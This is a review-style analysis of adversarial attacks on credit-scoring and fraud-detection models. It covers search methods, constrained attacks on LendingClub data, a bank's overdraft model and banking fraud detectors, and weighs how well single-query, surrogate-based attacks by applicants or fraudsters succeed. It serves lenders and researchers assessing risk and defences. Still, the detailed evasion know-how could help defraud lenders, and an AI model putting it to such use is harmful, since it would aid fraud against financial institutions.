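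Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that sophisticated search helps less when there are few options. Under strict rules, words that could be replaced had an average of only 2.6 permitted replacements. Always choosing the permitted word farthest from the original fooled a film-review classifier 12 per cent of the time, using about five queries. The most successful search method reached 22 per cent but needed about 2,500 queries. Repeatedly trying random replacements reached 17 per cent with 15 queries. A loan applicant who can plausibly claim only two or three purposes for the loan has a similarly small set to search.

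### Turning a choice into probabilities

Relaxation replaces the single choice with a weight for each option. The weights are at least zero and add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on A, B and C, the average is (0.3, 0.5). Because the weights can change in small steps, an attacker can use the gradient again.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, applied this to text with a formula known as the Gumbel-softmax:

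p_j = exp((θ_j + g_j) / T) / Σ_k exp((θ_k + g_k) / T)

Here p_j is the weight on option j, θ_j is the number the attacker optimises, and g_j is random noise that makes each draw different. A high temperature T spreads the weight across many options, while a temperature near zero puts nearly all of it on one. After optimising, the attacker uses the θ values as probabilities to draw an actual word for each position.

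A mixture may score higher than any real option. If an equal blend of two loan purposes scores 1 and each purpose alone scores 0, the gradient leads to the blend, but sampling then picks a single purpose, which scores 0. This can't happen if the score is linear in the weights, because a mixture's score is then the weighted average of its options' scores and can't exceed the best of them.

On a news-classification task, the attack reduced the accuracy of three language models from about 95 per cent to between 2.5 and 6.6 per cent. Across all tasks, accuracy fell below 10 per cent in almost every white-box test. These results are five years old and concern much earlier models. The attacks were also not single-query, because the researchers drew up to 100 texts for each input and stopped when one fooled the model. In the transfer tests, they optimised the attack on one model and then tried up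 to 1,000 texts on another. An attack on the news classifier took 107 queries on average.

A single-query attacker could test the candidates only on the surrogate before submitting one. Guo and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better with a looser requirement to preserve the original meaning. That fits the earlier theory, in which an attacker with an imperfect surrogate has to make a larger change.

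*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) adapted relaxation to tables and assigned a cost to every change. For example, switching to a Gmail address is easy and has a low cost, while obtaining an address from a provider that no longer accepts new users is impossible and has an infinite cost. After each gradient step, the method adjusts the weights so that they add up to 1 in every field and the total cost stays within the attacker's budget. The researchers trained their networks on the resulting mixtures but tested them with a slower graph search over the discrete data.

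That search took between one and ten seconds per example. At that speed, one pass over 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days, so they didn't use it for training. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem with language models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, where a discrete attack took about 128 times as much computation as one in embedding space. Speed therefore matters more to a defender, who has to attack thousands of records, than to an applicant, who prepares one application and can wait ten seconds.

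### Counts in transaction data

Transaction data are often discrete too, but their values have an order that loan purposes lack. A customer can look at three or four items, but not three and a half. In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (2019), Guo, Li and colleagues attacked the neural network that the Chinese shopping platform Taobao used to detect fake purchases, which dishonest sellers pay for to make their products look popular. The network's inputs included how many times a buyer had interacted with each category of goods over about 30 days, for instance by adding an item to the shopping cart.

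The attacker could only add interactions, up to a fixed total. Even so, 20 interactions can be spread over 100 categories in about 2 × 10²² ways. The researchers compared several ways of searching these arrangements. They measured the damage by average precision, which summarises how well a detector finds fraud without flagging honest purchases and has a maximum of 1. Without an attack, the detector scored 0.892.

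| Search method | Average precision, 20 added | Average precision, 30 added | Time per example, 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient, all changes made at once | 0.798 | 0.787 | 0.005 seconds |
| New gradient after each added interaction | 0.578 | 0.409 | 0.1 seconds |
| Relax to fractions, then round | 0.463 | 0.251 | 161 seconds |
| Search by scoring valid changes, no gradient | 0.434 | 0.238 | 129 seconds |

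Computing a new gradient after every interaction made the attack far more damaging than using one gradient to make all the changes at once. Part of the difference may be because the one-gradient attack could add only one interaction per category. The most damaging method in these tests used no gradient at all. It repeatedly tried adding an interaction, removing one it had added earlier or moving one between categories, and checked the detector's actual score each time. This took more than 1,000 times as long as the step-by-step gradient method, but still only two minutes, which is unlikely to deter someone preparing a fraud.

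With twenty added interactions, 54 per cent of fraudulent purchases evaded the detector when the buyer had some recorded activity, and 85 per cent did when the buyer had none. The additions were realistic, since sellers already used scripts that browse other goods before making a fake purchase. But the researchers attacked Taobao's model directly, using its gradients or unlimited access to its scores. The results therefore show how vulnerable the detector was to a well-informed attacker. They don't show how often an attack prepared on a surrogate would succeed.

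Guo, Li and colleagues then retrained the detector on examples from the step-by-step gradient attack. Its average precision on unaltered data stayed at 0.89, and none of the attacks they tried pushed it below 0.859, even with 50 added interactions. Taobao adopted this training in 2018. Later researchers have attacked sequences of bank transactions, which are also ordered in time.

### Tree ensembles

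Gradients don't help an attacker search for inputs that change a decision tree's score. The tree sorts applications through a series of questions, such as whether income is below $60,000, and assigns a value at the end of each path. An ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of boosted trees, combines the values from many trees. A small change in income usually crosses no threshold, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero, but the score jumps when the change crosses one.

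The thresholds in a tree ensemble make even a numerical field discrete. If the only income thresholds are $60,000 and $75,000, every income falls into one of three ranges, and the attacker needs to test just one value from each. The search is difficult because a tree can make the effect of income depend on several other answers, so the attacker has to consider combinations of fields.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that finding any input with a positive score from a tree ensemble is NP-complete in the worst case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle with many conditions into an ensemble with one tree per condition. For example, with 13 conditions, each tree adds 1 if its condition holds and subtracts 13 if it fails. A single failure outweighs all the successes, so the total is positive only if every condition holds.

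Ordinary ensembles turned out to be much easier. The researchers wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold question becomes a variable with the value 0 or 1, and other variables represent the path taken through each tree. Constraints keep the answers consistent (an income below $60,000 is also below $75,000), allow only one path per tree and require the total to cross the decision boundary. The solver then finds the smallest change that satisfies these constraints. An attacker can add a constraint that exactly one loan purpose is selected, so the solution needs no snapping. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the method can minimise any linear quantity, so the objective can also account for how difficult each change is to make.

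A faster method changes whichever single feature raises the score most, then repeats. It finds that feature by going through each tree once and noting which outcomes one change can reach. This method no longer guarantees the smallest total change. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes another approach, a graph search that looks for one path through each tree so that a single input could follow them all.

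Kantchelian and colleagues tested eight models, including neural networks and linear classifiers, on images of the digits 2 and 6. The standard boosted trees and random forest had error rates of at most 0.25 per cent, yet they were the easiest to fool under all four measures of change. A version of the boosted trees trained on more than 11 million altered images resisted attacks that changed few pixels, and their solver could not find the optimal attack within a day. But it was easier to fool than the original when the attacker could make small changes to many pixels.

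These attacks require full knowledge of the trees, so a single-query attacker can run them on a tree surrogate, or train a neural network as the surrogate and use its gradients, as Itzhakev and colleagues did against tree-based targets. The solver's exact answer is poorly suited to a single attempt because it stops just past the surrogate's thresholds. If the surrogate's score jumps at an income of $75,000 and the lender's at $76,000, an applicant who states $75,001 gains nothing from it. The attacker therefore needs a margin in the input fields as well as in the score.

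## Laboratory attacks on public lending data

Researchers can train a credit model on LendingClub's public loan records, attack it and count how many decisions change. The count is meaningful only if each altered record describes an application that could exist. Most of the searches in the previous section treated fields as independent, but many fields in a loan record depend on one another.

### What a valid altered record must satisfy

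In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues built a test dataset from about 1.2 million LendingClub loans. They kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or that the platform had written off, which made up about 20 per cent. They also removed every field the platform could not have known when the borrower applied, since a model trained on such fields would predict defaults far too easily.

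An altered record has to obey several rules. Some fields cannot change, and the researchers froze 19 features that LendingClub controls. The other fields must keep their type, so a number of accounts stays a whole number and a loan purpose stays one of the listed options. Each value must also lie within a range, which the researchers took from the lowest and highest values in the training data. The fields must also agree with one another. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. The dataset has ten such relations, seven of them non-linear.

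The monthly instalment shows how a relation can be non-linear. For a loan of amount A over n months at a monthly interest rate r:

instalment = A · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

At 1 per cent interest a month, the monthly instalment on a $10,000 loan is $332 over 36 months and $222 over 60 months. If an attack changes the term from 36 to 60 months but leaves the instalment at $332, the record is inconsistent.

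A search works better with a measure of how badly a record breaks a rule than with a pass-or-fail check. Simonetto and colleagues therefore turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the violation gets worse.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a is at most b | a − b, or zero if that is negative | 12 open accounts out of 10 in total: 2 |
| a equals b | Absolute difference | Instalment of $332 where the formula gives $222: 110 |
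| a is one of the listed values | Distance to the nearest one | Term of 50 months where the lender offers 36 or 60: 10 |
| Two rules must both hold | Sum of their penalties | |
| At least one of two rules must hold | Smaller of their penalties | |

In practice, the lender calculates the instalment, so an applicant can't submit a wrong one. The rule still matters to an attacker who tests applications offline on a surrogate. If they change the term without updating the instalment, the surrogate scores a record that the lender will never produce from the form.

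### Constrained Adaptive Attack, step by step

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe a revised version of the attack, known as CAA. It tries a fast gradient search first, then runs a slower search on any record for which the first one failed. The gradient search maximises:

L(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

Here ℓ measures the error of the model's output h(x) against the true label y, and the sum covers every rule ω. For a borrower who defaulted, increasing this error means making the model more confident that the borrower will repay.

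1. Start from the borrower's true record. The attack also makes a second run from a random point nearby, in case every path from the true record leads to invalid ones.
2. Compute the gradient of L and move the record. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, so the search keeps some of its momentum.
3. If the record is now too far from the original, pull it back to the limit.
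4. Recalculate any field that the other fields determine, such as the instalment.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75 per cent of the recent steps increased L, or if the best value of L has stopped improving.
6. Check the result against all the rules. An invalid record counts as a failure, even if it fools the model.

The slower search, called MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered records, produces new ones from them and favours those that break fewer rules, come closer to fooling the model and differ less from the original. In the 2023 tests, it ran for 100 generations with 100 new records per generation, producing 10,000 versions of each application. MOEVA uses the model's scores but not its gradients, so a single-query attacker would have to run all 10,000 versions through a surrogate model.

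The limit in step 3 is a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which treats all fields alike. If every field ran from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one field by half its range, or four fields by a quarter of their ranges each. For income, half the range could be a very large sum, because the range would extend to the highest income among roughly 900,000 training loans.

Simonetto and colleagues attacked only loans that had ended in default and that the model had correctly flagged. Their accuracy figures therefore measure default recall, the share of future defaulters that the model flags. When the attacker had full access to each model, the attack had these effects:

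| Model | Default recall before the attack | After the gradient search | After the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |

All five models are neural networks designed for tables. They caught similar shares of defaulters before the attack, so a lender comparing them on ordinary data could not have foreseen that recall would fall sharply in four of them and much less in STG. STG learns during training which fields to ignore, which may explain its resistance, since changing an ignored field does not affect the model's output. It also lost the least recall on the study's phishing and intensive-care datasets.

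An attack can also fail because it is weak. In the 2024 paper, CPGD, an earlier gradient method by the same group, left the default recall of all five models unchanged. In the 2023 version, an attack of the same name, on the same dataset and with the same distance limit, had cut RLN's recall from 68.1 to 1.9 per cent. The results probably differ because the researchers implemented the attack differently. A lender that tested RLN only with the weaker implementation would have concluded that the model was safe.

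### The same attack without access to the model

The 2023 version also tested attackers who knew less about the target. In the test closest to a real application, the attacker couldn't query the target and had none of its training data, but had other loans from the same distribution and knew the rules for valid records. The attacker trained a surrogate model with a different architecture from the target's and used it to prepare the altered records. The table gives default recall under three levels of access.

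| Target model | Before the attack | Full access | 10,000 queries per record | Surrogate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 23.1% |
| TabTransformer | 70.6% | 13.5% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| VIME | 66.6% | 6.6% | 26.9% | 28.9% |

Using only a surrogate model, the attacker got between 57 and 72 per cent of the flagged defaulters approved. The attack worked almost as well as one making 10,000 queries per record to the target against two of the three models, but much less well against RLN.

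That doesn't mean queries are worthless, because the query-based attacker used only the genetic search, while an attacker with a surrogate can also use its gradients. But when Simonetto and colleagues quadrupled the number of queries to 40,000, the attack became slightly less successful against all three models.

Keeping the training data secret gave little protection. Attackers who had the target's entire training set reduced recall to between 18.5 and 28.2 per cent, hardly better than those who had only similar loans. The choice of surrogate mattered more. Against VIME, the surrogate-only attack left recall between 18.0 and 39.7 per cent, depending on the surrogate's architecture and the random seed.

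Attackers who did not know the rules had almost no success. Recall stayed between 66.3 and 69.1 per cent, and the researchers concluded that an attacker "absolutely needs" domain knowledge. This result depends heavily on their scoring, which counts every invalid record as a refusal. A lender that calculates the instalment itself would have a valid record, with a score the attacker had not planned for. Some of those applications would presumably be approved, so not knowing the rules is probably less of a handicap than it appeared in the test.

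These success rates also do not carry over to other kinds of data. On a dataset of network traffic with 360 relations between fields, attacks with full access to VIME cut its recall from 95.1 to 40.8 per cent, but attacks prepared on a surrogate had no effect. On the LendingClub data, adversarial training, a defence covered in a later section, stopped nearly all the surrogate-only attacks on RLN and TabTransformer, but not those on VIME.

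### Learning the rules from data

Simonetto and colleagues identified the relations between fields by hand. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) automated this step with a method from database research. It searches a dataset for denial constraints, which are combinations of statements that cannot all be true of the same two records.

Take two loans with the same amount and the same term. If the first has the higher interest rate, it can't also have the lower instalment:

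not (A₁ = A₂ and n₁ = n₂ and r₁ > r₂ and instalment₁ < instalment₂)

An algorithm can find this rule by comparing many pairs of loans, without knowing the instalment formula. CaFA allows each rule a small number of exceptions, because otherwise a few mistyped records could keep it from finding a real rule.

Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of rules by how well it rejects records that could not exist (soundness) and accepts those that could (completeness). A strict set may do well on soundness but badly on completeness, because it rules out applications that are unusual but possible. Mined rules carry a further risk for an attacker who has only another lender's data. Some will reflect the arithmetic of loans, but others may reflect that lender's policies, such as never offering long terms on loans for a certain purpose.

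The attack has two stages. A gradient search called TabPGD looks for a small change that makes the model give a wrong decision while keeping every field within its type and range. A solver then adjusts the record until it satisfies the mined rules, while trying to preserve the wrong decision.

Earlier researchers had concluded that rules of this kind make a model harder to attack, because their attacks succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time when the rules applied. TabPGD succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time under the same type of rules. As with CPGD, the model had seemed harder to attack than it was because the earlier attacks were weak.

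CaFA assumes a white-box attacker, so its success rates don't apply to a loan applicant. But only the gradient search needs access to the model. Mining the rules requires only a sample of records, so a single-query attacker could do it with public loan data before attacking a surrogate model.

An outsider cannot learn the exact formula for some relations between fields. A credit bureau's score, for instance, depends on data that the applicant may not have. Itzhakev and colleagues faced a similar problem with intensive-care records, in which some fields were severity scores based partly on measurements missing from the dataset. They trained a regression model to predict each such field from the others and updated the field whenever the attack changed something. The altered record looks plausible, but the true score could still differ from the predicted one.

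### What an attack costs and what it gains

Two changes of the same Euclidean size can require very different amounts of effort. CaFA measures effort by the number of fields changed and by the largest change in any one field, after scaling the fields to make them comparable. This works for any dataset, but it treats choosing another loan purpose much like closing an account, which takes more effort.

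According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso instead measure cost in money, so someone has to put a price on changing each field. An attack is then a threat only if the expected gain exceeds the cost, as in the section on theory.

Suppose an applicant has two options. Choosing a different loan purpose costs nothing and has a 20 per cent chance of approval. Taking expensive short-term credit to pay down a card costs $300 and has a 60 per cent chance.

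| Value of approval | Expected net gain from changing the purpose | Expected net gain from paying down the card |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $80 | −$60 |
| $800 | $160 | $180 |

By success rate, paying down the card is three times as dangerous to the lender as changing the purpose. But an applicant who values approval at $400 would never pay down the card, and one who values it at $800 would gain only slightly more from doing so than from changing the purpose. The applicant also has to spend the $300 before learning the decision, whereas an attacker with unlimited trials could try the free option first and pay only if it failed.

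On this view, applicants for large loans can afford costlier alterations, so a model may be safe enough for small loans but too weak for large ones. A lender can also protect itself by making alterations more expensive, even if the model remains just as easy to fool. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to estimate the prices. The cost of a false statement is especially hard to estimate because it depends on the chance of getting caught.

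The attack takes little computing time. In the tests by Itzhakev and colleagues, training the surrogate and the models that ranked the fields took about four minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. Preparing each altered record then took less than a tenth of a second. A broker could therefore train one surrogate and reuse it for every client.

### How easily a lender could spot the altered records

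A separate anomaly check might still flag an altered application that the credit model approves. Itzhakev and colleagues tested this kind of check on their Twitter, intensive-care and video data. They trained an anomaly detector for each class and compared every altered record with genuine records that shared its new label. In lending, the check would compare an approved application with other approved applications, because an altered one can be unusual among them even if it is ordinary among all applications.

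They used two kinds of detector. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each record, and flags those it reconstructs badly. Each wrongly flagged less than 5 per cent of genuine records. The isolation forest caught the following shares of the records that had fooled the target.

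| Attack | Twitter accounts | Intensive-care records |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack (query-based) | 100% | 95–97% |
| Single-query, fields chosen at random | 14–29% | 50–65% |
| Single-query, fields chosen by importance | At most 20% | Below 30% |

On the video data, both detectors missed almost all the single-query records. One reason for the gap may be the number of fields each attack changed. On the Twitter data, the query-based attacks changed about 103 fields on average and the single-query attacks about seven. But the other query-based method, HopSkipJump, was also much harder to detect than the boundary attack, so using queries doesn't by itself make an attack easy to detect.

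These results should make lenders cautious about claims about how well anomaly detectors work. A detector tested only on the boundary attack, which needs far more queries than a lender allows, would appear to catch nearly every attack but could miss most single-query attacks.

Even a modest rate of false alarms would create a lot of extra work for staff. Suppose 100 of 10,000 approved applications contain alterations. A detector that catches 20 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest applications would flag 20 altered applications and 495 honest ones. Staff would have to investigate about 26 applications for each real attack they found.

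Average detection rates can hide differences between classes. On the Twitter data, the autoencoder caught half of the boundary attack's records, but all the records it caught came from one class. A lender cares far more about defaulters who pass as good borrowers than about the reverse, so it needs the detection rate for that direction alone. The attack success rates also combine both directions, because Itzhakev and colleagues drew equal numbers of records from each class.

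Another check calculated how much each field contributed to the model's output and flagged a record if any contribution fell outside the range seen in training records with the same label. It caught between 22 and 100 per cent of the successful single-query attacks on the Twitter data, depending on the target model and the attack, but at most 22 per cent on the intensive-care data. All the genuine training records pass by definition, but a new, honest application with an unusual combination of values might not.

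### How close the tests come to a real application

The studies gave the attacker very different access to the target, and only some of them used loans.

| Test | Access to the target | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Simonetto and colleagues, 2024 | Full | LendingClub and three other datasets |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Full | Three tabular datasets |
| Simonetto and colleagues, 2023, genetic search | 10,000 queries per record | LendingClub and two other datasets |
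| Itzhakev and colleagues, query-based | About 275 to 120,000 queries per record on average | Twitter, intensive care, video |
| Itzhakev and colleagues, surrogate | One submission | Twitter, intensive care, video |
| Simonetto and colleagues, 2023, surrogate | One submission | LendingClub and two other datasets |

Only the last test combines lending data with a single submission. Its surrogate models were trained on repayment records, not on the target's decisions, so it also meets the strict definition of a single-query attack. In that test, 57 to 72 per cent of flagged defaulters got past the target model, which is the most relevant of these figures for a lender.

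The test still made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The surrogate and the target were trained on loans made by the same platform, although Simonetto and colleagues suggest that the test can represent an attacker who uses one bank's public data against another bank. Both models also used the same fields, prepared in the same way. The researchers point out that lenders often compute additional features that outsiders don't know about.

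The attacker could probably also change more than a real applicant could, because freezing the fields that LendingClub controls may still let the attacker change some that come from the credit file. The study with six mutable fields is stricter in this respect.

The data contain only loans that LendingClub approved, so the "refused" applicants in the test are people the platform had accepted. The data exclude the applicants it turned down, who would have the most reason to attack the model. They may score further below the threshold and need larger changes to pass.

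The transfer results also lack a comparison with random changes of the same size. Some borrowers are so close to the threshold that almost any valid change might get them approved. If random changes got 30 per cent of flagged defaulters through, for example, the surrogate would account for only about half of the attack's success. The lender would lose the same money either way, but the remedy would differ, because hiding the model does nothing against random changes. Checking the fields that applicants fill in would help against both kinds of change.

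## Tests on the models and data of banks

In the LendingClub tests, the researchers trained the models they attacked. A few other studies come closer to real decisions because a financial institution supplied the data, the model or both. Most of these studies concern fraud detection rather than lending, so their success rates can't be applied directly to loan applicants.

### A Luxembourg bank's overdraft model

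BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, built a random forest to handle payments that would overdraw a customer's account. The model approves low-risk requests and passes the rest to an employee, who may overrule the model. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested it with the bank's help in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020). The model had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months and was 80 per cent accurate on requests outside its training data.

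The model uses 46 features, of which the researchers treated 16 as mutable. An altered request also had to satisfy the bank's constraints. For example, the payment still had to exceed the account balance, because otherwise there would be no overdraft to approve.

The researchers first tried three existing attacks. One works through the forest's trees in turn, and the other two use the gradients of a neural network trained to copy the forest's decisions. The attacks changed the decision on 75, 17 and 80 per cent of requests, but none of the altered requests satisfied the constraints. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for fraud models, points out that discarding invalid examples after an attack is not equivalent to searching for valid ones from the start.

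Adding constraints to an exact solver did not work either. Ghamizi and colleagues tried the solver of Kantchelian and colleagues on a public dataset with half as many features and only simple constraints, and it found no valid examples in 20 hours.

Their own method, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm and the forerunner of the MOEVA search in the LendingClub tests. It looks for the altered request x with the lowest value of:

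2 · p(x) + d(x, x₀) + 100 / amount(x) + 1,000 · penalty(x)

Here p(x) is the model's estimated probability that the request is a bad risk, d is the distance from the original request x₀, and the penalty measures how badly x breaks the constraints. The researchers scaled the terms, then weighted them to prioritize validity first and the size of the overdraft second.

Each search starts with 40 random variations of a refused request and scores up to 400,000 versions over 10,000 rounds. The researchers ran it on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused, which took about 24 days. They also removed parts of the formula to see which were necessary.

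| Search | Found a valid request | Changed the decision | Both | Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without the distance term | 0% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the amount term | 100% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Penalty term only | 0% | 57.2% | 0% | 0% |

Even a search that aimed only for validity found no valid requests, probably because nothing kept it close to the valid original request. The paper reports more than 13,000 successful examples, but they came from only about 340 original requests, with about 38 versions of each, so the success rate of 8.45 per cent is a better guide to the bank's risk.

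The algorithm read the model's probabilities throughout the search, while a customer sees only the decision, so this was not a single-query attack. On average, the successful searches ended with a risk probability only slightly below the refusal threshold. Requests with so little margin would often fail if the attacker had prepared them on an imperfect surrogate. However, 8.45 per cent is not an upper limit, since a better search might find more weaknesses.

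The researchers then used adversarial training, retraining the model with 4,000 of the successful altered requests, correctly labelled. When they ran CoEvA2 again on 4,000 new requests, it found no valid example that fooled the retrained model. This is evidence that the retraining protects against CoEvA2 with the same settings, but the researchers did not try a different attack on the retrained model or report its accuracy on ordinary requests.

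### German loans and a live fraud detector

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) reports that query-based attacks succeeded every time against a loan model, whereas only 13.6 per cent of altered transactions got past a fraud detector in commercial use. The difference appears to show how much an attacker's success rate falls without access to the target.

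The researchers trained their own loan model, a set of boosted trees, on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applications. They let the attacks change 16 of the 20 fields. Three standard query-based attacks initially failed on every application because they stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, while the model refused any application that scored above 0.192. Once the researchers gave the attacks the real threshold, all three succeeded every time. Lenders don't usually publish their thresholds, so a single-query attacker can't count on knowing them. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

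The other test used a production system whose operator the paper does not name. The researchers altered 44 fraudulent transactions using a surrogate model and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original, but accepted only six without a human check.

The two tests used different data, models and kinds of decision, so the fall from 100 to 13.6 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of losing access. The 100 per cent also partly reflects the method, because a query-based attack keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of time or options. A fair comparison would submit the same altered transactions to the surrogate and the target, but Cartella and colleagues do not report how many of the 44 evaded the surrogate.

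The production test is much closer to the single-query case. The researchers prepared each transaction offline and did not need to know the target's architecture, but they assumed that the attacker had the target's training data, which a loan applicant would not have. The sample is also small. Six of 44 attempts succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 27 per cent for the success rate. The rate might be higher if the attacker aimed for a lower risk score on the surrogate, as the researchers planned to do next, because each transaction would then have a wider margin.

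### Transfers from a hijacked account

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) studies a criminal who has taken over a customer's online account and wants to transfer money out of it. The researchers used about a million genuine transactions from one banking group, from 2012–13 and 2014–15. The data contained no known frauds, so they added artificial ones based on advice from the bank's experts.

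Bank fraud detectors combine each payment with the customer's history to calculate features such as the average amount over 30 days or the number of payments in the past hour. A criminal cannot set these features directly and in practice chooses only the amount and time of a transfer.

The attack therefore searches over real transfers. It picks an amount, then lists the times when the calculated features change. These come just after each of the victim's past payments and just after that payment drops out of a window of an hour, a day, a week or a month. The attacker computes the features for each candidate transfer, tests it on a surrogate and submits it only if the surrogate accepts it. The attacker does not use the bank's response to choose the next transfer.

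The researchers compared attackers with different levels of knowledge. The least informed attacker had the older dataset and a month of the victim's payments, but did not know the detector's features or training data. The attacker planned to make 20 transfers of €2,500, ten of €10,000 or five of €15,000 from each account. The table shows the range of results across these plans and the share of ordinary artificial frauds that each detector missed, which is one minus its recall in the paper.

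| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attack transfers missed | Victims for whom the bank detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 6.4% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Autoencoder with random forest | 10.3% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

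Banksealer was the only one of these detectors that the bank used. It missed 88.5 per cent of ordinary frauds in the researchers' tests, so the attack's apparently easy success against it is weaker evidence that the attack works than the random forest results are. Banksealer caught a larger share of the attacker's transfers when the amounts were high. The attack raised the share of frauds that the random forest missed from about 4 to more than 60 per cent.

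These rates cover only the transfers that the attacker submitted, after the surrogate had rejected between 30 and 50 per cent of those planned. A loan applicant could use a surrogate in the same way to decide whether to risk applying.

Knowing more about the detector made little difference until the attacker knew everything. Against the random forest, 60 to 63 per cent of transfers got through at the lowest level of knowledge, 57 to 59 per cent when the attacker had the detector's training data, and 52 to 65 per cent when they knew its features. With full knowledge the rate was 100 per cent, because the attacker tested every transfer on an exact copy of the detector and gave up those the bank would have caught. But the fully informed attacker did not always steal more. With five planned transfers per victim, they took €7.7 million from accounts that the random forest protected, compared with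 €8.1 million at the lowest level of knowledge.

In an appendix, Carminati and colleagues compared how often the same altered frauds fooled two different models, a comparison missing from the production test by Cartella and colleagues. They used gradients to alter the frauds to fool a neural network, then gave the same frauds to a random forest with the same features and training data. The attack fooled the neural network 99.3 per cent of the time and the random forest 16.1 per cent. Unlike the main attack, it changed the calculated features directly, so only someone inside the bank could carry it out.

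All the data came from a single banking group, so the results don't show whether an attack prepared with one bank's records would work at another. A loan applicant who trains a surrogate model on public data would depend on this kind of transfer.

### A few purchases before a credit decision

An applicant whose lender reads their bank statements can't change past payments but can make new ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) tested how much a few extra purchases could change a model's output, using transaction histories from three financial institutions. One dataset records which of about 332,000 clients defaulted on consumer credit.

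The researchers trained the target, a neural network that reads transactions in order, on 65 per cent of the data and the surrogate on the rest. The attack adds six random transactions to the end of a client's history, then uses gradient search and snapping on the surrogate to choose their merchant codes, which identify the type of shop or service. The attacker does not query the target before the finished history reaches it. This experiment is the closest in this section to a single-query attack on a credit decision.

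The six purchases changed the target's output for 56 per cent of clients when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. They changed it for 36 per cent when the surrogate had a different architecture and the target was slightly different, and for 86 per cent when the attacker had full access to the original target. Fursov and colleagues call their measure accuracy and compare it with the target's ordinary accuracy of 86 per cent. But their formula gives the share of outputs that stay the same, whether or not they were right, so subtracting it from the ordinary accuracy does not give the loss of accuracy.

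The 56 per cent also includes changes in both directions. The attack may have made some clients whom the model had classed as safe look like defaulters, which would harm those clients and not the lender. The paper doesn't report how many likely defaulters the attack made look safe, so the figure can't serve as an approval rate.

The purchases need not be expensive. In a test on another dataset, where the model predicted clients' ages, limiting the amount of the added transaction made no consistent difference. The model relied mainly on the merchant code. Like dummy card accounts, such purchases are genuine but are weak evidence of the ability to repay.

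The altered histories can look odd, however. In the age data, only 11 per cent of the transactions added by this attack used a merchant code already in the client's history. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect the attack, and it distinguished altered from genuine histories with at least 99 per cent accuracy on all four datasets. This task was easier than finding a rare attack among ordinary applicants, because the classifier was trained on examples of the same attack and half the histories in its test were altered.

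### What a fraudster can know and learn

Lunghi and colleagues argue that earlier research assumes card fraudsters know too much. Carminati and colleagues assume the criminal can see a victim's past payments, which would require infecting the victim's device. That is much harder than stealing or copying a card. Training a surrogate model usually requires transactions with fraud labels, which banks rarely release. Some detectors also use the history of the shop's payment terminal, which a thief could know only by controlling the terminal.

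Their alternative, FRAUD-RLA, starts without any transaction data and learns from the bank's decisions. For each new card, the program receives a few fixed details and draws the features it controls, such as the amount, from a probability distribution. If the detector accepts the transaction, the program adjusts the distribution to make similar choices more likely. The researchers compared it with imitation attacks, which draw values that resemble genuine transactions and do not adapt to the results.

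They tested both on simulated payments and on a public set of about 250,000 real card payments from 2013, but with detectors they had trained themselves. The table shows settings in which the attacker knew little. In the simulated data, the attacker didn't know the histories of the customer and the terminal. In the real data, the attacker didn't know half the features and couldn't change another quarter.

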